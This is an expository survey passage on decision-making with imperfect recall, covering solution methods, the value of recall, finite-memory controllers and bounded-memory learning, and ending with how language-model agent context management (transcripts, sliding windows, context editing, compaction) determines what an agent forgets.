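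Regret matching has a clear advantage over plain gradient descent but a smaller one over AMSGrad, which converged on more problems than any other method. On a search problem with 2.2 million points, AMSGrad finished in 23 minutes with a plan worth 15.87, while plain regret matching took almost two and a half hours to find one worth 16.36. However, the researchers tried 27 settings for AMSGrad on each problem and reported the one that converged best, whereas regret matching needs no such tuning.

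Convergence only means that the method has found a first-order optimum, which may not be the best plan. On a random problem with 42,000 points, RM⁺ converged to a plan worth 0.65, while Gurobi had found one worth 0.69 by the time it ran out of time. Gradient descent was at 0.55 when its run ended.

Much larger gaps are possible. Suppose an agent acts four times without being able to tell the occasions apart, and gets 16 only for the sequence left, left, right, right. If it goes left with probability *x*, its expected payoff is 16*x*²(1 − *x*)², which peaks at 1 when *x* is ½. Unless regret matching starts exactly at ½, it moves on its first step to always left or always right, both of which are worth 0. It then stays there, because the agent needs two of each action, so changing a single choice gains nothing. Gradient descent finds the best plan if it starts close enough to ½.

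Gradient descent has the opposite weakness. It can get stuck on a low peak in the middle when the payoff is much higher at both ends. Regret matching avoids this peak because its large first step takes it to one of the ends.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues also construct a family of problems on which all these methods usually fail. One of them has the payoff (*x*²⁰ − 0.1)²/0.1. The best plan is *x* = 1, which is worth 8.1, but from any starting point below about 0.89 the methods decrease *x* to 0, which is worth 0.1. The example is extreme because the agent would have to meet the same situation up to 40 times, but it shows that a few random restarts do not guarantee finding the best plan.

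### Proving that a plan is the best

For small problems, a computer can prove that no better plan exists. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, do this by writing the gap between a proposed maximum and the payoff in a form that clearly can't be negative. For the driver with two exits, the proof takes one line:

4/3 − (4*p* − 3*p*²) = 3(*p* − 2/3)².

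A square is never negative, so no plan is worth more than 4/3, and only *p* = 2/3 reaches that value. Larger problems need combinations of many squares. The method searches for them in stages, allowing more complicated expressions at each stage. In problems without absentmindedness, a version of the method is certain to find the exact maximum by stage *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of information sets.

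Zheng and colleagues used these proofs to check gradient descent on random payoff polynomials, running it from 100 starting points on each. On average, 71% to 88% of the starts reached the true maximum, depending on the size of the problem, but on some polynomials only about 1% did. With payoffs of degree four, the proofs took about 4 seconds for six information sets and 44 minutes for nine.

Hill climbing would be safe if the payoff were concave, meaning that its graph never curves upwards, because every first-order optimum would then be a best plan. But Leon and colleagues proved that, for the general class of games with polynomial payoffs, even checking for concavity is NP-hard when the polynomials have degree three or higher.

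### Forgetting on purpose in poker

Despite these difficulties, poker researchers add forgetting to a problem that doesn't have it, because the full game is too large to solve. They solve a smaller version, called an abstraction, in which the program treats similar hands as the same.

Suppose the program sorts hands into 10 groups in each of four betting rounds. If it remembers the group from every round, it has to plan for 10,000 sequences of groups by the last round. If it forgets the earlier groups, it can sort the hands in the last round into 10,000 groups and play them much more precisely with the same amount of computation. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games*, abstractions of this kind were a key part of the first programs to beat the best humans at no-limit Texas hold'em.

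Poker researchers can choose what the program forgets, so they can avoid the hardest cases. They usually solve the smaller game with counterfactual regret minimization, then judge the resulting plan by how well it does in the full game. This method runs regret matching at every information set and weights the results as if the player had been trying to reach that set. For an absentminded player, it isn't clear whether that should mean reaching it once or several times. The method has guarantees only for a few mild kinds of forgetting, so the 2026 benchmark applies regret matching directly to the derivatives of the payoff.

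### Teams as one forgetful player

Partners in bridge share a goal but can't tell each other their cards. Like Isbell's organisation, such a team is equivalent to one player, who knows one partner's cards when making that partner's bid and has forgotten them when making the other's. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, conversely, giving each information set of a forgetful player to a different person produces an equivalent team.

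In one example, Ann sees a random bit, 0 or 1, and publicly announces 0 or 1. Her teammate Bob and their opponent then guess the bit. The team gets 1 if Bob is right and the opponent is wrong, and −1 otherwise. If Ann and Bob randomise separately, the best they can guarantee is −½, because anything Bob learns from the announcement, the opponent learns too. But they can toss a coin in secret beforehand and agree that Ann will tell the truth on heads and lie on tails. Bob then always knows the bit, while the opponent can only guess, so the team averages 0. If we treat the team as a single forgetful player, the secret coin toss is a mixed strategy.

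Carminati and colleagues convert such a game into one with perfect recall, so that standard methods can solve it. The new game can be pictured as played by a coach who sees no private cards but remembers every instruction given so far. At each decision, the coach chooses a rule, such as "bid if you have an ace, otherwise pass", rather than a single action. This gives the coach many more options. With three possible actions and ten possible hands, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules for a single decision.

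The converted game can be exponentially larger than the original. Carminati and colleagues shrink it by merging branches that leave the coach in the same position, so the tree becomes a network whose paths can rejoin. This network is at most roughly (*b* + 1)^(*k* + 1) times the size of the original tree, where *b* is the largest number of actions at any decision and *k* measures how much the player can forget, or how much the teammates' private information differs. With three actions, the multiplier is 64 for *k* = 2 and about 4 million for *k* = 10. The method works only if the players always know how many moves have taken place, which rules out absentmindedness. In tests on standard team games, it was much faster than earlier methods when *k* was small.

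## How much better an agent does if it remembers

Forgetting makes good plans harder to find, and even the best plan for an agent that forgets may have a lower payoff than the best plan for one that remembers everything. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures this loss by comparing the best payoff in a problem with the best payoff in a version where the agent forgets nothing.

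### Restoring memory and nothing else

For a fair comparison, the second version should restore what the agent forgot without adding any new information. Berker and colleagues therefore split each information set only as far as necessary. Two points stay together exactly when the agent's record of past information sets and actions is the same at both. The result is called the coarsest perfect-recall refinement because every other way of giving the agent perfect recall makes at least these splits. For example, the traveller's evening information set splits into one set for each platform number she might have heard.

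Perfect information would often require more splits. Suppose someone tosses a coin out of the agent's sight. On heads, the agent gets 3 for going left and then right. On tails, it gets 1 for going right immediately. It gets 0 for anything else. The agent can't tell its three decision points apart.

| What the agent can tell | Best plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | left with probability ⅓ each time | ½·3·⅓·⅔ + ½·⅔ = ⅔ |
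| whether it has already moved | left, then right | ½·3 = 1½ |
| that and the coin | left then right on heads, right on tails | ½·3 + ½·1 = 2 |

Memory accounts for the rise from ⅔ to 1½. The rest of the gain comes from letting the agent see the coin, which it otherwise never sees and so could not remember.

The distinction depends on how someone draws the tree. Suppose we add a moment before each decision when the agent sees exactly where it is but has only one option, and it then forgets what it saw. These moments don't change what the agent can achieve, but restoring its memory would now give it perfect information, so whoever draws the tree has to decide what the agent really observed.

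For an agent acting alone, the value of recall is

(best expected payoff with perfect recall) ÷ (best expected payoff without it),

where no payoff is negative. It is never below 1, because an agent that remembers more can ignore the extra information. In the coin example it is 1½ ÷ ⅔ = 2.25.

### Loss from absentmindedness

If a problem has no chance events and no absentmindedness, the value of recall is 1. The agent can pick the ending with the highest payoff and plan to take every action that leads there. It never needs two different actions at the same information set, so it reaches that ending with certainty and, like the man with the forgotten password, loses nothing by forgetting.

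An absentminded agent may need different actions on different visits to the same information set, but it has to use the same probabilities each time. It has the best chance of reaching a given ending if it chooses each action with a probability equal to the share of visits that require it. To get home, the driver has to continue once and exit once, so the highest probability he can achieve is ½·½ = ¼. Berker and colleagues call this number the absentmindedness coefficient of the ending. For an ending *z*, it is

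*α*(*z*) = the product of *p*(*a*)^*n*(*a*),

taken over all actions *a* on the path to *z* at information sets that the path visits more than once. Here *n*(*a*) is the number of times the path takes *a*, and *p*(*a*) is the share of visits to that information set on which it does so.

Without chance events, an agent with perfect recall can always reach the best ending, *z*\*. A forgetful agent can aim for the same ending and reach it with probability *α*(*z*\*). Since no payoff is negative, its expected payoff is at least *α*(*z*\*) times the payoff at *z*\*, so the value of recall is at most 1/*α*(*z*\*).

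With perfect recall, the driver would get home every time, for a payoff of 4. Without it, his best plan is worth 4/3, so his value of recall is 4 ÷ (4/3) = 3. This is below the bound of 4 because some of his failed attempts to get home end at the motel, which is worth 1. If the motel were worth 0, his best plan would be worth 1 and his value of recall would equal the bound.

The ratio also changes if the same amount is added to every payoff. Deck and Sarangi added 1 to each of the driver's payoffs in their experiment, which leaves his best plan unchanged but lowers the ratio from 3 to 5 ÷ (7/3), or about 2.1.

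The loss from forgetting can grow very quickly with the number of visits. In an extreme example from Berker and colleagues, Lenny chooses left or right *n* times, where *n* is even, and loses his memory after each choice. He gets 1 if he goes left for the first half and right for the second half. Any mistake ends the game with 0. The best he can do is toss a fair coin each time, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With 20 choices, that is less than one in a million, whereas with perfect recall he would succeed every time.

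### Loss from chance events

An agent with perfect recall can adapt its later actions to each outcome of a chance event it has seen, while an agent that forgets the outcome may have to follow a plan that suits only some of them. How much the agent can lose by forgetting therefore depends on how many different endings a single plan can lead to.

Berker and colleagues limit this number using the branching factor of a chance event, which is a sum over the event's outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if no other chance event can follow it. Otherwise, it counts as the largest branching factor among the chance events that can follow. A coin toss alone has a branching factor of 2. If heads leads to the roll of a six-sided die and tails leads to no further chance event, the toss has a branching factor of 6 + 1 = 7.

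Without absentmindedness, the value of recall is at most *β*, the largest branching factor in the tree. The best plan with perfect recall needs no randomness and leads to at most *β* endings. The plan's expected payoff is the sum of each ending's payoff times its probability, so at least one ending contributes at least 1/*β* of the total. A forgetful agent can plan to take every action on the way to that ending, and will then reach it with the same probability.

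With perfect recall, the traveller would get 4, half of it from each platform. Without it, she could get 2 by always waiting and going to platform 1, but she gets 3 because she can take the taxi when she hears "2".

The bound is exact in Berker and colleagues' second extreme example. Dory sees one of *n* equally likely signals and must report it correctly twice to get a payoff of 1. After the first report, she forgets both the signal and her answer. She can always get the first answer right, but she has to guess the second, so her best expected payoff is 1/*n*. With perfect recall it would be 1, so the ratio is *n*. Remembering only her first answer would be enough to get the full payoff, since she could copy it.

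Forgetting an observation can also leave an agent no worse off. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, describe a team in which Alice and then Bob choose heads or tails after the roll of a die with faces 0, 1 and 2. They win if their choices match on an even number or differ on an odd one. Alice can tell a 2 from the other numbers, but Bob sees nothing. If we treat the team as a single player, that player has forgotten Alice's observation by the time Bob chooses. Matching is at least as good as differing whatever Alice sees, so the team wins two-thirds of the time with or without memory. The value of recall is therefore 1, even though the branching factor is 3.

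In problems with both absentmindedness and chance events, the value of recall is at most *β*/*α*, where *α* is the lowest absentmindedness coefficient in the tree. The forgetful agent may have to aim for just one of *β* endings, and it may reach that ending only *α* times as often as an agent with perfect recall.

| Problem | Best payoff | With perfect recall | Value of recall | Bound *β*/*α* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
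| Forgotten password | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Forgotten branch | 3 | 3.5 | 1.17 | 2 |
| Traveller | 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Patient who needs one tablet | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Unseen coin | 0.67 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 8 |
| Driver with two exits | 1.33 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Driver with three exits, home worth 10 | 1.83 | 10 | 5.47 | 6.75 |

### The largest possible loss

The bound often overstates the loss from chance events, because *β* doesn't depend on what the agent forgets. For problems without absentmindedness, *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact maximum value of recall that any payoffs on a given tree can produce.

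In their main example, five guests sit around a table, with one dish between each pair of neighbours. One guest is hungry, and each is equally likely to be the one. The agent learns which guest it is and then forgets. It comes to the two dishes beside that guest, one after the other, and has to turn each dish towards one of the two guests next to it. It recognises the dish but doesn't know who is hungry. It gets 1 if both dishes end up facing the hungry guest.

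With perfect recall, the agent always succeeds. Without it, the agent has to send each of the five dishes in a fixed direction. Two neighbours can't both have the dish between them, so at most two of the five guests can get both of their dishes. The agent therefore succeeds at most 2/5 of the time, which makes the value of recall 5/2. The branching factor gives an upper bound of 5 on this value.

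For any tree, this number can be found by assigning weights to the endings that a pure plan for an agent with perfect recall can lead to. The endings that any single forgetful plan could reach must have a total weight of at most 1. The plan's ratio is the largest total weight its endings can have under this limit, and the number for the tree is the highest ratio of any such plan. In the example, each guest gets a weight of ½, for a total of 5/2.

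If this number is small, the agent can't lose much by forgetting, whatever its payoffs turn out to be. This is useful to someone who has to set a privacy rule, for example, before knowing what the agent will do. But the number is very hard to compute. *What You Earn from What You Learn* shows that the problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe contains problems harder than any in NP. Even with fixed payoffs, computing the value of recall is NP-hard. The payoff with perfect recall is easy to compute, so anyone who knew the ratio could work out the forgetful agent's best payoff, which is itself NP-hard to find.

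### When more memory adds a bad plan

The comparisons so far assume that the agent finds the best plan. If it settles for whichever EDT equilibrium it finds, it can do worse after gaining memory.

Suppose an agent goes left or right twice. It gets 1 for going left both times, 0.01 for going right and then left, and 0 if its second move is right. If it forgets its first move, its only EDT equilibrium is to go left both times. If it remembers, another equilibrium is to go right and then left, but to go right second if its first move was left. This plan earns only 0.01, but the agent can't do better by changing only its first move, because it would then go right and get 0. Changing only what it would do after going left makes no difference, because it never goes left first.

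Berker and colleagues exclude this plan with a stricter concept, the EDT-Nash equilibrium. They consider a series of plans that come ever closer to the agent's plan but give every action some probability. At each information set, the most that an agent who has reached it could gain by changing its action must shrink to 0 along the series. Under these plans, the agent in the example sometimes goes left first. It could then get 1 by going left again, while its plan gives it almost nothing. This gain doesn't shrink to 0, so the plan fails. Lambert and colleagues had already devised a similar concept for CDT equilibria. With perfect recall, both concepts allow only optimal plans, so an agent acting alone can't lose by gaining perfect recall. When several parties are involved, gaining it can harm everyone.

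Gaining only part of its memory can still hurt an agent. The absentminded agent that chooses between *a* and *b* twice has only one EDT equilibrium, choosing *b* both times, for a payoff of 2. If it learns which step it is at but still forgets its first choice, it is in the same position as the man with the password. Even the stricter concept then allows it to keep the plan of choosing *a* both times, for a payoff of only 1.

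### Choosing what to remember

Designers can seldom give an agent perfect memory, so they have to decide which distinctions are worth keeping. Berker and colleagues model this by allowing the designer at most *k* splits, each of which divides one information set in two. One split can be enough, as it is for Lenny, who succeeds every time if he knows whether he is in the first or the second half of his choices. Perfect recall would separate all *n* of his decision points, but the extra splits would not improve his results.

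Finding the best splits is NP-hard, even for a designer who can look up the optimal strategy for any set of splits. Suppose a machine can have one of 30 faults, and each repair kit on a long list fixes three of them. The agent learns the fault, but by the time it chooses a kit, it remembers only one of ten possible notes. It can always choose correctly only if some ten kits cover all 30 faults and the designer gives each of those kits its own note. There are more than 10²³ ways to sort 30 faults into ten groups, and no known method finds the right grouping quickly in every such problem.

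The most useful thing to store may be something the agent works out from its observations. Suppose it sees two coin tosses and later has to say whether they matched. If it remembers only one toss, it is right half the time, no better than with no memory. If it stores "same" or "different", which takes no more space, it is always right.

An agent acting alone doesn't need to remember its own actions if it remembers its plan and everything it has observed. A plan without randomness allows only one action at each point, so the agent can work out what it did. It needs a record of its actions only if it chose at random or might not have followed the plan.

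Forgetting an observation has much the same effect as choosing an action before making the observation. The traveller would do equally well if she first picked a platform, then rang the station, then decided whether to wait. Gimbert and colleagues prove that every problem without absentmindedness has an equivalent problem in which the agent forgets only its own actions, though the equivalent problem's decision tree may be exponentially larger.

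*Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff, 2026) studies agents that get only partial observations of a changing world and have a fixed number of bits of memory. It proves that some minimum loss is unavoidable, however the agent uses those bits. This loss depends on how often the agent faces situations that require different actions, how much worse a wrong action is in those situations, and how much doubt remains about the right action given the agent's memory and current observation. If the current observation is enough to determine the right action, the agent needs no memory at that point. A memory that keeps only the latest observations keeps them regardless of these three factors. If the traveller had such a memory, a few unimportant phone calls in the afternoon would be enough to displace the platform number.

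## Agents that choose what to store in a small memory

In the problems so far, the decision tree determines what the agent forgets, and Piccione and Rubinstein don't let the agent take notes. An agent with a small notebook has to decide what to write down, often before it knows what it will need. Computer scientists and engineers usually study such agents with a model suited to tasks with no fixed end.

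### Belief states

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes a changing world whose current state the agent can't see directly. As Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it, a POMDP has six parts:

- a set of states
- a set of actions
- the probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*
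- the expected reward *R*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*
- a set of observations
- the probability *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) of observing *o* after action *a* has led to *s′*

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight.

In one example, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening either door restarts the game with the tiger behind a random door.

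The agent's history gets longer with every step, but the agent can replace it with a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible current state. After action *a* and observation *o*, Bayes' rule turns the old belief *b* into a new one:

*b′*(*s′*) = *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) · Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · *b*(*s*) / *P*(*o* | *a*, *b*), summed over all states *s*.

The agent starts with a probability of ½ that the tiger is on the left. Hearing it there once raises this to 0.85, and hearing it there again raises it to 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. Opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85·10 − 0.15·100 = −6.5 after one sound and about 6.7 after two.

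The agent can discard the history without doing any worse if it keeps its current belief. The future depends on the past only through the current state, so two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for everything that can happen next, whatever the agent does. The same plan is therefore best after both. For example, the agent has the same belief after hearing "left, right, left" as after hearing "left" once. It doesn't need the history to update its belief either, because the update uses only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation.

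However, a belief consists of exact probabilities, which can take infinitely many values. A memory of fixed size can't store all of them.

### Finite-memory controllers

A finite-memory controller carries forward only one of a fixed number of memory states. With *B* bits it has at most 2^*B* of them. As Kutay and colleagues define it, the controller has two rules, either of which may involve chance:

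- **Action rule.** The memory state and the current observation determine the action.
- **Update rule.** The memory state, the observation and the action determine the next memory state.

A small controller is enough for the tiger problem. The best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the door on the side where it heard the tiger less. The agent only has to store the current lead, from −2 to 2, which takes five memory states. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent has to wait for a lead of five, so the counter needs eleven states. Kaelbling and colleagues note that there is no known bound, based on the size of a problem, on how large the best controller may have to be.

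A controller can't distinguish two histories that leave its memory in the same state and end with the same observation. All such histories form one information set, so whoever designs the update rule also chooses the information sets. In the tiger problem, "left" and "left, right, left" belong to the same set. The second history begins with the first, so the controller is absentminded. Every controller becomes absentminded if it runs for long enough, because there are finitely many combinations of memory state and observation, and one must eventually recur. This doesn't hurt the tiger controller, because the best action is the same for all the histories it confuses.

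*Finite-Memory Strategies in POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* (2019) proves that a finite-memory controller can always come as close as desired to the best long-run average reward. An agent that sees only the most recent part of its history may not be able to, because it eventually loses any early cue, even one that could be stored in a single bit.

*Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) points out that an agent with such a window also has to keep its own past actions. In the tiger problem, sounds the agent heard before it last opened a door are useless. An agent that kept only the sounds wouldn't know which ones to ignore.

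Kutay and colleagues calculate exactly how much each bit of memory adds to the reward of an agent that tracks an object on a ring of *K* positions. The object moves a few positions at each step, and the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it names the right position. A sensor reports either the position, in which case the agent needs no memory, or only the latest movement. After a movement report, the best *B*-bit controller is right with probability 2^*B*/*K*, provided that 2^*B* divides *K*. On a ring of 16 positions, that is half the time with three bits and every time with four.

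### What one bit can do

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) describes a world with two states that look identical to the agent. In the first state, action A gives a reward of *R* and moves the agent to the second. In the second, action B gives a reward of *R* and moves it back. The wrong action in either state gives a reward of −*R* and leaves the agent where it is.

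An agent without memory is always in the same information set. If it always chooses A, it earns *R* at most once and then loses *R* at every step. If it chooses A with probability *p*, it leaves the first state with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*. In the long run it therefore spends a share 1 − *p* of its time in the first state and *p* in the second. It chooses correctly with probability

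(1 − *p*)*p* + *p*(1 − *p*) = 2*p*(1 − *p*),

the same expression as for the patient at the medicine cabinet. Its average reward per step is −*R*(1 − 2*p*)², which is highest at *p* = ½, where it is 0. As Isbell's result implies, randomising can help here only because the agent is absentminded.

With one bit of memory, the agent can alternate between A and B, so it earns *R* at every step except possibly the first.

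| Policy | Long-run average per step | Total if *R* = 1 and each reward counts 90% as much as the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | −*R* | −8 at best |
| Fair coin toss | 0 | 0 on average |
| Alternating, with one bit | *R* | at least 8 |
| Seeing the true state | *R* | 10 |

The bit records only the agent's own last action. A log of the last hundred observations would be useless, because they are all the same.

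Singh and colleagues nevertheless recommend searching for good random memoryless policies, because estimating the hidden state takes a lot of computation and requires strong assumptions about the world. But they also show that there may be no memoryless policy that is best at every observation, since raising the value of one observation can lower the value of another. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Littman proved that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, although such policies do fairly well in many problems.

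### Telling two coins apart

A small memory also limits how much an agent can learn from endless evidence. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 60% of the time or one that lands heads 40% of the time, and the agent guesses which after each flip. If it could keep an unlimited count of heads and tails, its error rate would fall toward 0.

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found the lowest long-run error rate for an agent with *m* memory states and an update rule that doesn't change over time. If the two hypotheses have prior probabilities π₀ and π₁, it is

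*P*\* = (2√(π₀π₁γ^(*m* − 1)) − 1) / (γ^(*m* − 1) − 1).

Each possible observation has a likelihood ratio, which is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. γ is the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. The formula applies only if γ^(*m* − 1) is at least the ratio of the larger prior to the smaller.

*The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) notes that with equal priors the formula reduces to 1/(γ^((*m* − 1)/2) + 1). For the coin, the ratio is 1.5 for heads and ⅔ for tails, so γ is 2.25 and the error is 1/(1.5^(*m* − 1) + 1). The error is about 0.23 with four memory states and 0.40 with two, so an agent with two states does no better after a million flips than after one.

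The rule that gets close to 0.23 is a modified version of a simple counter. In the simple counter, the states are numbered 1 to 4, and the agent moves up one state on heads and down one on tails, or stays put if it can't go further. It guesses "60% heads" in states 3 and 4. If the coin does land heads 60% of the time, the agent is in each state 1.5 times as often as in the state below. It is therefore in the upper two states 2.25 times as often as in the lower two, which gives an error of 1/3.25, or about 0.31.

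The agent can lower its error by ignoring most of the flips that would take it out of state 1 or state 4. It then spends nearly all its time in these two states, where its guesses are most reliable. State 4 is still 1.5³ = 3.375 times as common as state 1, so the error falls towards 1/4.375, or about 0.23, as the agent ignores more of these flips. It can get arbitrarily close to this limit but can't reach it, because an agent that ignored every such flip would stay for ever in whichever end state it reached first.

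An agent could instead use its memory to store the latest flips. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, point out that this wastes most of the memory, because the order of the flips doesn't matter. For the 60/40 coin, the error rates are:

| Memory | Latest flips | Simple counter | Counter that rarely leaves its ends (limit) |
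|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 bits | 40% | 31% | 23% |
| 3 bits | 35% | 16% | 5.5% |
| 4 bits | 35% | 3.8% | 0.2% |

The last column requires a source of randomness. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, show that for any number of memory states, there are problems where every rule with that many states and no randomness does barely better than guessing, while a random rule with two states is almost always right. Hellman also proves that for any one problem, a fixed number of extra bits of memory makes up for the lack of randomness, however large the memory already is. Berg and colleagues show that this number has no upper limit across problems.

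The update rule also has to stay the same over time. Thomas Cover had shown earlier that four states are enough to bring the error down to 0 if the rule can change from flip to flip. But the agent would then need to know how many flips it had seen, and keeping that count indefinitely takes unlimited memory.

### Biases that a small memory makes optimal

Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, shows that ignoring evidence against its current view can be the best policy for an agent with a small memory, even though it looks irrational. In her model, the world is in state H or L with equal probability, and each signal is correct with probability *ρ*. After each signal, there is a small, constant chance that the process ends. When it ends, the agent chooses H or L and gets 1 if it is right.

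The best rule is again a counter that rarely leaves its end states. As the chance of ending approaches 0, an agent with *N* memory states is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*)^(*N* − 1)). With *ρ* = 0.6 and five states, this is about 84%. An agent that never left an end state would be right only 69% of the time, so it has to leave occasionally in response to contrary evidence.

Over a short run of signals, the best rule produces several familiar biases:

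- **First impressions.** An agent with three states starts in the middle. The first signal takes it to one end, where it may then ignore a long series of opposing signals.
- **Polarisation.** Two agents have four states each. One starts in state 2, leaning towards L, and the other in state 3, leaning towards H. Both receive the signals L, H, H. The first moves to state 1 and will probably stay there, while the second moves to 2, then 3, then 4. The same evidence has made both more certain of opposite views.
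- **Overconfidence and underconfidence.** With three states and *ρ* = 0.6, an agent in an end state is right about 69% of the time, and that is how confident it is there. After a single signal it should be only 60% confident, but after twenty signals in a row for the same side it should be almost certain.

Wilson compares the second case with a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies on whether it deters crime, and both groups became more convinced of their original view. The model shows that a rule that is best in the long run can produce this pattern. The model is weaker evidence about why the participants did so, since anyone can remember more than four states of opinion.

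Wilson also proves that every optimal rule passes Piccione and Rubinstein's modified multiself test, so the agent can't gain by changing a single response, even when it knows it is ignoring evidence. This result depends on the constant chance of ending. With a known deadline, the agent might infer from its memory state how much time was left, and then want to deviate. In the *Econometrica* version, Wilson (2014) describes the optimal rule as an equilibrium among many players, with a new player in charge of each memory state in each period.

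### What is worth keeping

The best memory keeps the distinctions that future decisions depend on. RECAP, a method by Kutay and colleagues, applies this idea by giving the agent a short list of representative beliefs and storing only one belief's position on the list. At each step, the agent updates the stored belief with the new observation, acts, predicts how the world will change, and rounds the result to a belief on the list. The method chooses the list partly by how much the agent would lose if rounding led it to the wrong action. On 11 test problems, RECAP did better than other methods with the same amount of memory.

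A memory that keeps the entries that look most relevant or striking can miss the one the decision depends on. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, consider a log in which entries alternately grant and withdraw a program's permission to use a database, so only the last valid entry matters. Suppose a memory keeps *b* entries according to how relevant or alarming each one looks, regardless of order. Swapping the last two entries reverses the correct answer, but if the memory has kept neither, its contents are the same for both logs. With *m* entries about the same permission, its average error on such pairs of logs is at least ½ − *b*/(*m* − 1). If it keeps 5 entries out of 101, that is 45%, hardly better than a coin toss. A memory with room for only one entry makes no errors if each new valid entry replaces the old one.

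This works because the agent knows in advance what it will have to decide, but agents often don't know that. *CoEM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sampled questions from three tests that require combining facts from several documents. In 32% to 45% of the questions, some of the evidence seemed relevant only in light of later text. A reader with a small memory may have discarded it by then.

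## How a language-model agent fits the theory

A language-model agent's action at each step depends on the text in its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to working memory. Finding the agent's information sets therefore requires looking at what the harness puts in the window.

### The same text, the same information set

Treat each call to the model as one decision and the model's whole reply as the action. Let *x*(*h*) be everything in the context window when the harness calls the model after history *h*. The model turns this text into probabilities for possible replies, and the software draws one of them. If two histories put the same text in the window, every reply has the same probability after both. The information sets are therefore

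*I*(*x*) = all histories *h* with *x*(*h*) = *x*,

with one set for each text that can appear in the window.

The model makes a new random draw at each call, so its policy is a behavioural strategy. To follow a mixed strategy, it would have to write the result of an early draw into its context window and keep it there.

The agent has perfect recall if *x*(*h*) = *x*(*h′*) always implies exp(*h*) = exp(*h′*), that is, if the current text always determines every earlier text and reply.

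In some ways the theory fits a language-model agent better than it fits people. Two texts are either identical or not, so the information sets automatically divide the histories into separate groups. For people this has to be assumed, which excludes a driver who would recognise the first junction but is confused at the second. Tewolde and colleagues add that it is clear what an AI agent will and won't remember, whereas human memory is hard to predict. Piccione and Rubinstein also assume that the agent never forgets its strategy, and fixed weights guarantee this. But the model can lose a plan that it writes down during a task, because that plan is ordinary text.

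"Text" must include everything the model receives, even parts that people can't read. For example, when OpenAI's API compacts a conversation, it returns an encrypted item that carries forward the earlier state and reasoning. Two context windows that look the same to a developer may therefore belong to different information sets because their encrypted items differ.

### What each memory design forgets

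The simplest harness sends the full transcript. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdMem*, describe this as the standard baseline, in which the window contains every action and observation so far:

*a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂, …, *aₜ*, *oₜ*.

Each earlier text is the beginning of the current one, so the agent has perfect recall. It also can't be absentminded, because the text gets longer at every step and so is never the same twice.

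Even a transcript that looks complete can have gaps. With some older Claude models, Anthropic's interface removes the model's reasoning from earlier turns. If such a model picks a secret number in its reasoning and then asks the user to guess it, the model can no longer see the number when the user answers. It has forgotten part of its own action, like the man who forgot his password.

A sliding window keeps only the most recent steps, so the agent forgets both what it observed and what it did before them. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces can manage the window this way, dropping the oldest text first. The agent is also absentminded if the same stretch of steps can occur twice. If the stretch does recur, the agent doesn't randomise, and its surroundings respond the same way each time, it repeats that stretch forever.

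Other harnesses delete only some of the old text. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a method that removes old tool results once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, but by default keeps the last three. The harness leaves a placeholder for each result it removes, and the model's own requests stay visible. The agent is then like the traveller who knows they rang the station but not which platform they were told. It has forgotten an observation but none of its actions. If a developer chooses to delete the details of the requests too, the agent also forgets what it did.

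With compaction, a summary replaces the older steps. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACON*, write the rule as

*h′* = *f*(*h*) if the history *h* is longer than a set threshold, and *h′* = *h* otherwise,

where *f* is a language model that writes the summary. All histories with the same summary end up in the same information set. As Kang and colleagues stress, nothing guarantees that the summary keeps the details the task requires. The agent may forget observations, actions or both, and it is absentminded if the same summary can come up twice in one run.

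Developers can reduce these losses. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option to keep the last few turns word for word. In one of its standard summary prompts, Anthropic asks for the work done so far, the next steps, and the approaches that failed and why. But in Anthropic's example, 2,000 to 3,000 tokens replace a history of nearly 100,000, so most of the detail is lost.

Long tasks may need several summaries, each based on the last. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of an instruction never to call the production database directly, which may remain in the first summary but disappear by the third. If each summary kept such a detail with probability 80%, the detail would remain after three summaries only about half the time.

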